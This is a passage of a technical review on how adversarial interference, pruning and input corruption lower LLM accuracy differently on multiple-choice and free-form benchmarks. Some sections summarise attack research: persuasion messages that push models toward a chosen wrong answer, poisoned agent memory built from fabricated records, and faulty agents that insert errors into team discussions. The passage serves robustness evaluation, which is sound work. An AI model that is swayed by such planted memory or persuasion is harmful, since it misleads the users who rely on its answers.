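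Guessing accounts for some of the accuracy the model kept without the video. Of its accuracy above chance, the model kept 29% on average, ranging from 12% on the Perception Test benchmark to 45% on EgoSchema. On EgoSchema, which has five options per question, accuracy fell from 80.6% with the video to 47.6% without it. Guessing alone would score 20%, so the other 28 points or so came from the wording of the questions and options, or from what the model had learned in training. Piercy and colleagues point out that they cannot tell general knowledge from memorised test items, because the training data is secret.

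Rules that use no model can beat chance. The researchers tried five, such as choosing the longest option or the one least like the others, and the best rule for each benchmark scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. Gemini without the video beat these rules on all six benchmarks, by 10.8 points on average. When the researchers kept the video but hid the question and options and asked only for a letter, accuracy fell to roughly chance.

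Models can also answer many multiple-choice reading questions without seeing the passage. Eltahir and colleagues tested eleven models on RACE, a set of English exam passages with four-option questions. The models averaged 91% with the passage and 52% without it, and the best of them still answered 67% of the questions correctly without it.

If an attack only makes the passage useless, the model can still answer as it would have without the passage, so the average RACE score should fall by at most 39 points, rather than the 66 points that separate it from chance. The score could fall further if the altered text misleads the model into giving up answers it would have got right without the passage.

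In a team of agents, the discussion is the text that an attack can corrupt. An agent that could answer an MMLU question alone does not need the discussion, so nonsense from another agent should do little harm. Another agent could do more harm by persuading it to abandon the right answer. A researcher could separate these cases by comparing the attacked team with a single agent working alone, but Xie and colleagues did not report that agent's score.

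Part of a free-form score can also survive adversarial inputs. A model may know a famous scientist's biography by heart, or write a correct program from the function's name alone. Piercy and colleagues did not test their questions with both the options and the video removed, so their experiment can't show whether multiple choice protects a score more than free-form answering.

Eltahir and colleagues compared two formats on the same questions. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list. With five four-option questions, the model chooses from 20 options for each question, so its chance of guessing a given answer falls from 25% to 5%. Ruling out a question's own weak options is also no longer enough, because the list contains good answers to other questions.

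Pooling lowered accuracy for every model, and on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, the weaker models lost the most. The strongest model lost 3 points and the two most affected lost 24. Weak models had evidently gained more from eliminating options. A strong model weakened by interference would probably also rely on elimination more than before, which would limit the drop in its multiple-choice score.

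The researchers then removed the passage, images or video and measured the share of accuracy that each format lost. Ordinary multiple choice lost 56% on QuALITY, 43% on RACE and 34% on the video test Video-MME. The pooled versions lost 49%, 37% and 27%. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, ordinary multiple choice lost 35% and the pooled version lost 36%.

The pooled version lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than ordinary multiple choice on three of the four benchmarks. It leaves less room for guessing and elimination, so it should have lost a larger share if those had kept the scores up. Correcting for chance widens the gap on RACE, where ordinary multiple choice lost about 59% and pooling roughly 40%. Perhaps the questions that a model can still answer in a pool are the easy ones, which it could have answered without the passage. In any case, much of the surviving accuracy seems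 to depend more on the questions than on how the options are presented. Both formats list the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how free-form answers would have fared.

The QuALITY figures also come from a selected set of questions. Before the experiment, Eltahir and colleagues removed the 49.7% of questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. Random guessing would have met that criterion on 15.6% of questions. About half of the questions in the unfiltered test would therefore be of little use for studying corrupted passages.

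### Attacks that push accuracy below chance

All these floors assume that the interference damages the model's knowledge without directing it to a particular answer. An adversary who argues for one wrong option can push accuracy below them, because a fully persuaded model always picks that option instead of sometimes guessing correctly.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o-mini first selected the most plausible wrong option for each question. If the tested model answered correctly, the researchers sent it three successive messages saying the wrong option was correct, usually with an argument or an emotional appeal, and asked the question again after each message. Accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3% for GPT-4o, from 43.1% to 12.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 37.4% to 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model.

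GPT-4o-mini's 12.4% reflects more than random guessing, although it is close to the score guessing would produce on a test with about ten options. The researchers challenged only initially correct answers, so questions the model first got wrong could not add lucky guesses. GPT-4o-mini kept 29% of its initially correct answers, whereas random guessing would have kept about 10%. Llama kept only 3.35%. Calculated on the challenged questions alone, the normalised drop is 57% for GPT-4o, 79% for GPT-4o-mini and 107% for Llama.

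A loss of 107% of a model's above-chance accuracy means that the model scored below chance. The attack led it to wrong answers instead of leaving it to guess, so chance was the wrong floor to use. Five-agent teams also scored below chance on MMLU, falling to 19.6% when most of their members gave misleading reasoning.

Some scoring systems hide below-chance accuracy. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how its leaderboard subtracts the chance level, rescales the result and sets anything below chance to zero. Setting these scores to zero does no harm in a ranking of models, but under interference it would give a persuaded model the same score as a guessing one. *None of the Others* (2025) uses the same correction under the name Cohen's kappa but keeps the negative values, which can go down to −1/2 on questions with three options. A robustness test should also keep negative values.

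A score below chance doesn't prove that a model was persuaded. In one run without video on QBench-Video, where chance is 37.3%, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 17.3% under the official grader. Piercy and colleagues found that the model had put most of its answer letters in parentheses, which the grader did not accept. The same answers scored 50.8% under a more lenient grader. Checking which wrong answers a model gives can usually show whether it was persuaded, since a persuaded model will keep choosing the attacker's option.

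Evaluators should therefore report the raw drop, the normalised drop, clean accuracy and the chance level. The raw drop shows how much worse the system performs for its users, and the normalised drop gives a fairer comparison between formats when the damage is undirected. An attack that argues for a particular wrong answer can reduce accuracy to zero in either format, so dividing the raw drop by clean accuracy alone gives a better comparison. By that measure, the inferior-answer attack of Xie and colleagues reduced accuracy by 19% on the multiple-choice tests, instead of the 25% in the table above, and still by only 8% on the free-form tasks.

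## Picking an answer from a list and producing one

In Xie and colleagues' main comparison, guessing accounts for only a small part of the gap between the accuracy drops on HumanEval and MMLU. Some of the rest may arise because a model has to write its answer on HumanEval but only choose one on MMLU. A disturbance can stop a model from writing the right answer but leave it able to pick that answer from a list with three wrong ones.

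### The ranking argument

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which has 151,936 tokens in the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Greedy decoding adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the process. To produce a particular answer this way, the model must score each of the answer's tokens above every other token in the vocabulary. If a grader instead compares the scores of four listed options, the right option only has to score higher than the other three in a single comparison.

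Suppose a test asks which metal is liquid at room temperature, and each possible answer is a single token. These invented scores show the effect of a small disturbance:

| Token | Score before | Score after | Listed as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 9.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Gallium | 8.4 | 8.5 | No |
| Bromine | 8.2 | 8.2 | No |
| Iron | 5.0 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Copper | 4.5 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Zinc | 4.0 | 4.1 | Yes |

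Before the disturbance, mercury led its closest rival outside the list of options by 0.6 points and its closest rival on the list by 4.0, so changing the multiple-choice answer takes a much larger disturbance. When mercury loses one point, it falls from first place to third, and a model that decodes greedily writes "Gallium". In the multiple-choice version, mercury still leads iron by 2.7 points, so the model picks the right option.

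The protection depends on which wrong answers the test lists. If gallium replaced zinc among the options, the same disturbance would make the model fail in both formats.

If both formats used the same scores, accuracy on one-token answers could never be lower in multiple choice than in free form, because the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary also scores higher than any three others. But listing the options changes the prompt and therefore the scores, and models sometimes pick a wrong option on questions they answer correctly without a list. So the argument is a reason to expect smaller drops in accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but exceptions are possible.

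It also applies only partly when a model reasons in writing before it chooses, as on MMLU-Pro. The model picks each token of the reasoning from its whole vocabulary and only the final letter from a short list. The agents in Xie and colleagues' study discussed each question in writing, so their multiple-choice answers had less of this protection than the example suggests.

### A paired-format test on pruned models

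The clearest evidence for the ranking argument comes from pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed so that they need fewer computing resources to run. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a method called WANDA to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B without retraining it. They then gave the intact and pruned models the same questions with and without answer options.

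The questions came from TyDiQA, a reading test that pairs each question with a passage. The researchers used 200 questions in each of nine languages because the same pruning harms some languages far more than others. Without answer options, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

Each question appeared in three formats. In open generation, the model saw no options and wrote a short answer by greedy decoding. In candidate-shown generation, the prompt listed the right answer and three wrong ones, but the model still had to write its answer. In multiple-choice scoring, the researchers compared the likelihoods of the options' texts. The mean normalised drop, which allows for guessing, was 0.21 in open generation, 0.10 in candidate-shown generation and 0.05 in multiple choice, where raw accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Even with that allowance, open generation lost about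 four times as much as multiple choice.

Different questions could still be failing for different reasons without this showing in the averages, so Wen and colleagues also tracked individual questions. They selected the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both open generation and multiple choice. After pruning, the model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from the options on 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

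Lucky guesses can account for only a few of these cases. With four options, guessing should produce about three questions lost in both formats for every lucky guess, but few questions were lost in both.

The token ranks closely match the invented example. On questions that the model still got right after pruning, but only in multiple-choice form, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning. On questions that even the intact model had failed, the median rank was 17.

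Asked "When were the Azores discovered?", the intact model wrote "Around 1427", which was the reference answer. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", although it still ranked the first token of the right answer third and still picked the right option from a list. This answer is vague rather than false, but the grader marked it wrong because it didn't match the wording of the reference answer. Some of the accuracy loss in open generation may therefore be a loss of precision or a change of style.

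Another result supports this suspicion. When Wen and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, the gap between the intact and pruned models in open generation shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have made the right answer easier to produce, but it also showed the models how long and specific an answer should be. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility.

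### How much the options helped

In candidate-shown generation, the list of options helped only by supplying the right answer, not by showing what kind of answer the test expects. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list and 75.8% with a list that included the right answer. When the researchers removed the right answer and left only the three wrong ones, accuracy was 42.2%. With four unrelated options, it was 32.1%.

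The wrong options might also have been too easy to dismiss, so the researchers replaced them with the three answers from elsewhere in the test that were spelled most like the right one. With these options, pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, a drop of 2.9 points compared with 3.2 for the original options. The share of questions that the pruned model still answered correctly only in multiple-choice form hardly changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

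This control is weaker than it looks because both sets of wrong options were answers to other questions, while the passage in the prompt belonged to the question being asked. The right answer would usually appear in that passage and the wrong ones often would not, even if their spelling was similar. A damaged model could therefore do well by favouring whichever option appeared in the passage. Wrong options from the same passage, like those in the answer pooling of Eltahir and colleagues, would have been harder to rule out.

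By the ranking argument, multiple choice would be an even harder test if the options included the wrong answer that the pruned model writes when given no options. The model already produced that answer instead of the right one under greedy decoding, so it would probably often choose it in multiple choice too. The multiple-choice drop is thus small partly because the options omit the model's most likely mistakes.

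### Recovering the answer by sampling

If pruning only pushes the right answer a few places down the ranking, a search beyond the top token should often find it. Wen and colleagues tested this on 100 questions per language. Besides greedy decoding, they drew ten random samples from each model and checked whether any contained the right answer. They also used beam search, which here kept five promising partial answers at once.

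| Method | Intact model (%) | Pruned model (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.9 | 37.8 | 9.1 |
| Right answer among ten samples | 57.0 | 56.3 | 0.7 |

With beam search, the drop was 2.9 points. Pruning hardly reduced the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. A user would not get these accuracies, because someone has to know the right answer to find it among the samples.

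The pruned model failed 560 of the 900 questions under greedy decoding, and ten samples recovered the correct answer to 30.2% of those. Many of the 560 failures were not caused by pruning, because the intact model also failed about 478 questions. Across five repetitions with different random seeds, sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures, compared with 19.5% of the intact model's.

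Sampling recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. The Bengali result fits poorly with the idea that pruning merely demotes answers, since the pruned model got half of the Bengali questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats right only in multiple choice. Wen and colleagues suggest that more of the loss may be genuine in languages that the tokenizer handles badly. Matching the options to the passage could explain why the model could still answer multiple-choice questions in those languages.

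### Other models, and where the pattern fails

The researchers found the same pattern on a second reading test, XQuAD, and in two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. On TyDiQA, the share of questions that survived only in multiple choice was 38.7% for Mistral and 49.6% for Phi. In all of these tests, the normalised drop was larger in open generation than in multiple choice.

The researchers pruned Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. Only the two largest, with 8 and 14 billion, lost clearly more accuracy in open generation than in multiple choice. The smaller ones lost as much or more in multiple choice. Pruning had apparently left them unable to identify the correct answer even when it was listed.

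Wen and colleagues hypothesize that larger models store the same knowledge in several places, so that some of it survives. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini had a large gap despite being smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a robustness test, multiple-choice scores hold up only while the disturbance leaves the model some ability to tell the right answer from the others.

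### How the softmax step amplifies small changes

To find the cause of the difference, He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compared three stages of computation in pruned models: the hidden representation (a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far), the token scores calculated from it, and the probabilities calculated from the scores. Pruning usually changed the hidden representation and the token scores only slightly, and the probabilities much more.

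The last stage uses the softmax function, which turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Because the function is exponential, adding one point to a token's score at T = 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. In the invented example, mercury's score fell by 11%, from 9.0 to 8.0. If the six tokens were the whole vocabulary, mercury's probability would fall by about half, from 49% to 25%. Among the four listed options, it would fall only from 97% to 89%.

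He and colleagues derive an approximation for small changes. They measure the shift between the old and new probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

Δz is the change in each token's score, and the variance gives more weight to tokens that were already likely. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Uneven changes among the likely tokens shift the probabilities most, and those tokens are the main candidates for the next token in a free-form answer. The approximation closely matched the shifts that the researchers measured when they removed single layers from a model.

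Softmax can't explain every failure, however, because it preserves the order of the scores. The token with the highest score also has the highest probability. The amplification directly affects a model that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the choice changes only if another token's score overtakes the highest one, which happens before softmax. The closeness of the top few scores therefore matters more than the softmax step in this case. He and colleagues also describe how a changed token alters the text that the model continues from, which can add to the damage.

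Removing eight attention layers (the parts that let a model combine information from different words) from Qwen-2.5-7B greatly changed the probabilities of its top tokens on multiple-choice questions. The option letters A, B, C and D were mostly not among those tokens. Their probabilities were low, shifted less and often kept the same order. A grader that compares only the letters' probabilities can therefore mark an answer correct even when the model would have begun a free-form answer with something else.

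The same pruned model did about as well as the intact model on multiple choice. But when it had to write its own answer to a question about how many clips a girl had sold to her friends over two months, it wrote half a sentence followed by a long string of digits.

### The Mistral results

He and colleagues also removed layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on ordinary benchmarks. Besides the attention layers, they tried removing eight MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

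| Benchmark | Format | Intact model | Eight attention layers removed | Eight MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five tests | Multiple choice | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | Free-form | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | Free-form | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | Free-form | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the attention layers, the model lost a quarter of its accuracy on GSM8K and almost none on MMLU. Without the MLP layers, it solved no GSM8K problems but still scored 59.1% on MMLU. Testing only on MMLU would have missed most of this damage.

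Accuracy on NQ-Open, which consists of factual questions with short answers, also fell by a quarter without the attention layers. So free-form accuracy can fall well behind multiple-choice accuracy even when the answers are short. The HumanEval result is much less informative, since 4.9% of 164 problems is only eight programs.

Unlike the test by Wen and colleagues, this comparison between benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the format. But accuracy fell to zero on GSM8K and by only three points on MMLU, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of questions alone.

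### Whether damaged inputs have the same effect

Pruning deletes a model's attention layers, whereas an attack on a deployed model changes its input. The pruning results are therefore relevant to robustness only if damage to the input disturbs the scores in a similar way.

The ranking argument may also apply to adversarial prompts, because a changed prompt alters the hidden representation and, through it, the scores, and the argument doesn't depend on where a disturbance comes from. If typos or irrelevant messages shift the scores more or less at random, thousands of tokens could overtake the right one in a free-form task, but only the three other listed options could in a four-option multiple-choice task.

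But a damaged input can also remove information needed to answer the question. Wen and colleagues' pruned models still had the full passage. If the passage is missing a crucial sentence, a model may be unable to write or recognise the answer, in which case its accuracy should fall in both formats.

Unlike pruning, an attacker can also choose which answer the disturbance favours. In the invented example, a false message in favour of gallium would ruin the free-form answer but might leave the multiple-choice answer intact, because gallium is not an option. A message in favour of iron promotes a wrong answer that is on the list. This fits the reversal that Xie and colleagues found between false information and advocacy of an inferior answer. Their accuracy figures can't confirm this explanation, because that would require measuring how the attacks changed the token ranks.

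### Corrupted text, images and sound

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions that came with text, images or video, and sound, then damaged these inputs by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the recording. The main test was multiple choice, but the researchers also ran a version without options, in which the models wrote short answers and two people graded them without knowing which condition each answer came from.

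These are the average drops under the five kinds of damage that they tested in both formats:

| Damage | Multiple-choice drop (points) | Drop without options (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many words deleted | 11.28 | 13.64 | 2.36 |
| Heavy visual noise | 11.39 | 14.22 | 2.83 |
| Some words deleted, heavy visual noise | 10.01 | 12.25 | 2.24 |
| Many words deleted, heavy visual noise | 8.28 | 9.80 | 1.52 |
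| Some words deleted, heavy visual noise, some sound muted | 6.36 | 7.95 | 1.59 |

In every case, accuracy fell more without options than with them, but the difference was only 1.5 to 2.8 points. The drops without options were about a fifth to a quarter larger, whereas pruning had lowered accuracy by roughly three times as many points in open generation as in multiple choice. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that the damage removed evidence needed in both formats. Another is that these models had to write their multiple-choice answers in a fixed format, while Wen and colleagues only compared the likelihoods of the options.

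The comparison may not use the same questions for both formats. Kang and colleagues ran the version without options only on questions that people could still answer after the damage, but the multiple-choice column repeats the averages from their main results, which cover a larger set. Some questions in that set had become unanswerable, which probably inflated the multiple-choice drops, so the true difference could be larger than the table shows. The researchers give no margin of error for this difference.

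Guessing also complicates the comparison, because chance accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is 25%. The 14 models averaged 73.8% on the clean versions, so their drop of 11.39 points under heavy visual noise is about 23% of their accuracy above chance. The drop of 14.22 points without options is proportionally larger only if clean accuracy without options was below about 61%. This is plausible, because questions are usually harder without options, but Kang and colleagues do not report the figure. Their results are evidence that the noise also lowers free-form accuracy, but only weak evidence that it does so more than for multiple choice.

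### Poisoned memory

The damage in that experiment was random, whereas *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate manipulation. It studied agents that summarise past experience into a short memory and consult it when making later decisions. An attacker who influences that memory can change what the agent does. In one scenario, an agent handling customer-support tickets should keep two tickets separate if they come from different accounts. If fabricated records describe such tickets being merged with good results, the agent may learn to merge them.

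The researchers built 1,016 cases and wrote each as both a multiple-choice question listing three possible actions and a free-form question that didn't list them. An attack succeeded if poisoned memory led the agent to take the attacker's preferred action. The success rates cover only decisions that the agent got right both with no memory and with a clean memory.

These are the success rates for each kind of attack, averaged over six models from 2026:

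| What the attack changed | Multiple choice (%) | Free-form (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory's text, written directly | 55.8 | 76.8 | 21.0 |
| Genuine records, replaced with fabricated ones | 54.7 | 57.0 | 2.3 |
| The situations that the records described | 62.1 | 65.0 | 2.9 |
| Which records the agent kept | 67.0 | 76.7 | 9.7 |
| The order of the records | 68.4 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
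| Average | 61.6 | 68.9 | 7.3 |

All six models were more vulnerable on average in the free-form version, and remained so when the researchers rebuilt the agents with different software. But much of the gap came from the attack that wrote directly into memory. The attack using fabricated records, which was most like the false information used by Xie and colleagues, succeeded almost equally often in both formats. The multiple-choice version was more vulnerable in five of the 30 combinations of model and attack.

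Pan and colleagues warn that these differences may not be due to format alone. Although both versions started from the same cases, separate quality checks left 994 multiple-choice cases and 897 free-form ones. The rule about which decisions count then excluded different decisions for each model and format. For example, if a model failed a difficult decision in the free-form version even with clean memory, that decision would be excluded from the free-form success rate but might remain in the multiple-choice one.

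The warning matters because the selection could bias the difference in either direction. A paired estimate would use only the decisions that the same model got right in both formats before the attack, as Wen and colleagues did before pruning. Pan and colleagues have released their test cases and evaluation code, so other researchers could run that comparison.

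## How errors add up over a long answer

A few mistakes can cause a large drop in score under all-or-nothing scoring, as on HumanEval, but only a small one under partial credit, as on Biographies.

### The same mistakes under two scoring rules

Suppose that an answer takes n steps and that each step goes wrong with probability q, independently of the others. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the expected score is the probability that every step is right:

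(1 − q)ⁿ

With partial credit, the average score is 1 − q for an answer of any length, where q is the error rate per step. If interference raises q from 1% to 4%, the model makes three more mistakes per hundred steps on average. For a 20-step answer, this lowers the all-or-nothing score from 82% to 44%, but the partial-credit score only from 99% to 96%.

The all-or-nothing drop depends heavily on length:

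| Steps | Score at q = 1% (%) | Score at q = 4% (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 95.1 | 81.5 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 44.2 | 37.6 |
| 60 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 46.1 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 13.4 |

The accuracy lost to adversarial inputs grows as answers get longer. It shrinks again for very long answers, because an answer of 200 steps is seldom fully correct even without interference. Multiple-choice questions are also scored all-or-nothing, but a model that only has to output a letter can go wrong at just one step. All-or-nothing scoring lowers accuracy most when many steps must all be right.

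*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that (1 − q)ⁿ is at most e^(−qn), and the two are nearly equal when q is small. So the score depends mostly on qn, the expected number of mistakes per answer, which rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the 20-step example.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the longest task a model can complete with probability s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − q) steps. A model with an error rate of 1% per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, compared with about 17 at an error rate of 4%.

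Under false information, the decentralised team of Xie and colleagues lost about as much accuracy on Biographies as on HumanEval, but the rate of added mistakes may differ between the two. If a program took 20 independent steps, a rise in the error rate per step, q, from 0.9% to 2.9% would explain the whole fall from 84% to 55% on HumanEval. That is two extra mistakes per hundred steps. If Biographies gave partial credit, the share of wrong facts rose from 30% to 55%, which is 25 extra mistakes per hundred facts.

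Recasting the task lowered accuracy far more on HumanEval than on Biographies. Strict scoring probably contributed to this gap, but not because small errors added up, since a program that solves the wrong problem can fail every test even if it has no bugs.

Even without adversarial inputs, scores that count an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement also fall quickly as requirements are added. In *SWE-IF* (2025), which tests whether models follow instructions while writing code, even the best models followed a single instruction less than 90% of the time. With three or more instructions, most of the advanced models followed all of them in fewer than half of the tasks. If a model followed each of three instructions 79% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would follow all three 49% of the time.

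### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that q stays constant, but each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. An early mistake could therefore make later ones more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best open-weight model in the test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

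The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a wrong total carried forward can't explain the effect.

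Larger models handled a long, correct history better than small ones, but size did not protect them from a history full of errors. Reasoning before each answer did protect against those errors. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in one turn, GPT-5 with reasoning did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Under the simple formula, that is about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

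The agents in Xie and colleagues' experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, which has no thinking mode, so their own mistakes may have led to more mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues put the errors into the model's own past answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether errors in another agent's messages have the same effect.

In biographies, the feedback seems to be weak. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write a biography, falsified its first sentence and let the model write the rest again. One altered sentence moved Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. These are the percentages of facts that were correct:

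| Part of the biography | Original opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1 | 83.0 |
| Second sentence | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The false opening had almost no effect on what followed. In unaltered biographies, an error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, and hardly affected later facts. This doesn't contradict the result of Sinha and colleagues, because they filled up to a hundred turns with errors and Zhao and colleagues falsified one sentence. The effect may also have been small because an actor's birth date has little bearing on which films they made.

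Accuracy fell with length, from 94.5% of facts correct in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. If so, q can rise over a long answer even when no error causes another.

The biographies each contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, and 90.8% of these were correct. If errors were independent, all-or-nothing scoring would count only about 0.3% of the biographies as correct. Interference could hardly lower that score, so all-or-nothing scoring can understate damage as well as exaggerate it.

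### Clustered, harmless and repaired errors

Even if q is constant, the formula can be far off when errors are not independent. For 20-step answers with an error rate of 4% per step, it gives an all-or-nothing score of 44%. The actual score could be as low as 20% if no answer contained more than one error, or as high as 96% if all the errors fell in a few answers that were wrong at every step. If errors came in bunches of four, there would be one bunch for every five answers on average, and about 82% of answers would have no errors. The partial-credit score would be 96% in all of these cases.

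*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a solution in which errors cluster. A model with some of its layers removed calculated a farm's weekly egg production by writing 32 × 6 = 364 and then 364 × 7 = 2,448. The correct products are 192 and 2,548. The first mistake was enough to make the final number wrong, so the second would not have changed the score from a grader that checks only that number.

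Many steps also carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that nearby words largely determine the rest. They replace the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the error rate for the other tokens. A 200-token answer with a 1% error rate throughout would be entirely correct 13% of the time. If only 18 of those tokens had that error rate and the rest were always correct, the answer would be entirely correct 83% of the time.

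This correction to the simple formula is plausible, but Arbuzov and colleagues combined other researchers' findings and did not measure the three quantities together on any benchmark. The division also fits code less well than prose, because a missing closing bracket stops a program from running even though the bracket depends mostly on nearby text.

Models can also repair mistakes. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The small model Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500, a set of harder problems.

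Three DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors on GSM8K. But in 55% to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. This still happened when the researchers hid the question before the models gave their final answer, so the models were not simply solving the problem again.

The models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from planted ones. When their unaltered reasoning on GSM8K ended in a wrong answer, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases, calculated from the published shares. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because models make mistakes mostly on questions they find hard, while the planted errors were also in easy ones. It also leaves out any mistake a model made and corrected before its reasoning ended.

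Other work is more pessimistic about whether models can correct their errors. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open-weight models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers showed them where their reasoning had gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and can lower accuracy. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. A plausible falsehood inserted by an attacker may likewise be harder for a model to notice than an obvious error such as 3 + 4 = 6.

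### Faulty agents on four tasks

Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared free-form tasks with different scoring rules in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both old models by now. These are the results, averaged over both models and both methods:

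| Task | Answer | Scoring | Clean score | Drop (points) | Share of clean score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Program | All tests must pass | 73.2 | 22.6 | 31 |
| Mathematics | Solution to a trick problem | Right or wrong | 42.2 | 9.9 | 23 |
| Text evaluation | Win, tie or lose | Right or wrong | 51.1 | 5.4 | 11 |
| Translation | Translated sentence | Graded from 0 to 100 | 70.6 | 4.7 | 7 |

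Translation is a free-form task, yet its score fell the least. The score came from BLEURT, a model that rates how closely a translation matches a reference, so a translation with one wrong word can still get partial credit. Code had the strictest scoring, and its score fell the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this order to code and mathematics demanding more rigour than the other two tasks.

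The small drop in text evaluation is misleading because the task is multiple-choice with three options, so guessing alone would score about 33%. The teams' clean score was only about 18 points above that, and they lost 30% of this margin, almost the same share as in programming. The 30% figure is very uncertain because the test had only 80 questions and the clean score was close to chance. Still, the table gives no good reason to think this task was more robust than programming.

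Two of the six systems, Self-collaboration and SPP, ran only the programming task, so the code average also covers more systems than the other averages. Leaving them out reduces the code drop for GPT-3.5 with inserted errors from 25.6 to 22.0 points. In the same set-up, mathematics lost 4.9 points, text evaluation 3.6 and translation 2.2, so the extra systems don't explain why code lost the most.

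The researchers also inserted errors into the output of a single GPT-3.5 agent working alone. By default, they corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences. Accuracy on code fell from 58.4% to 15.2%, while the translation score fell only from 68.4 to 61.1. The smaller drop in translation, even without other agents to correct the errors, fits an explanation based on scoring, although the inserted translation errors may simply have been milder.

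The code result also roughly indicates how many errors are harmless. The corrupted agent kept about a quarter of its original accuracy, presumably because some of the changed lines did not affect the tests. Teams with the same kind of corruption kept 60% of theirs, so the other agents must have repaired many of the harmful errors.

When the researchers inserted more errors into every message from the faulty agent, accuracy fell more slowly than the simple formula predicts:

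| Corrupted lines per message (%) | HumanEval accuracy, average of six GPT-3.5 teams (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7 |
| 20 | 39.1 |
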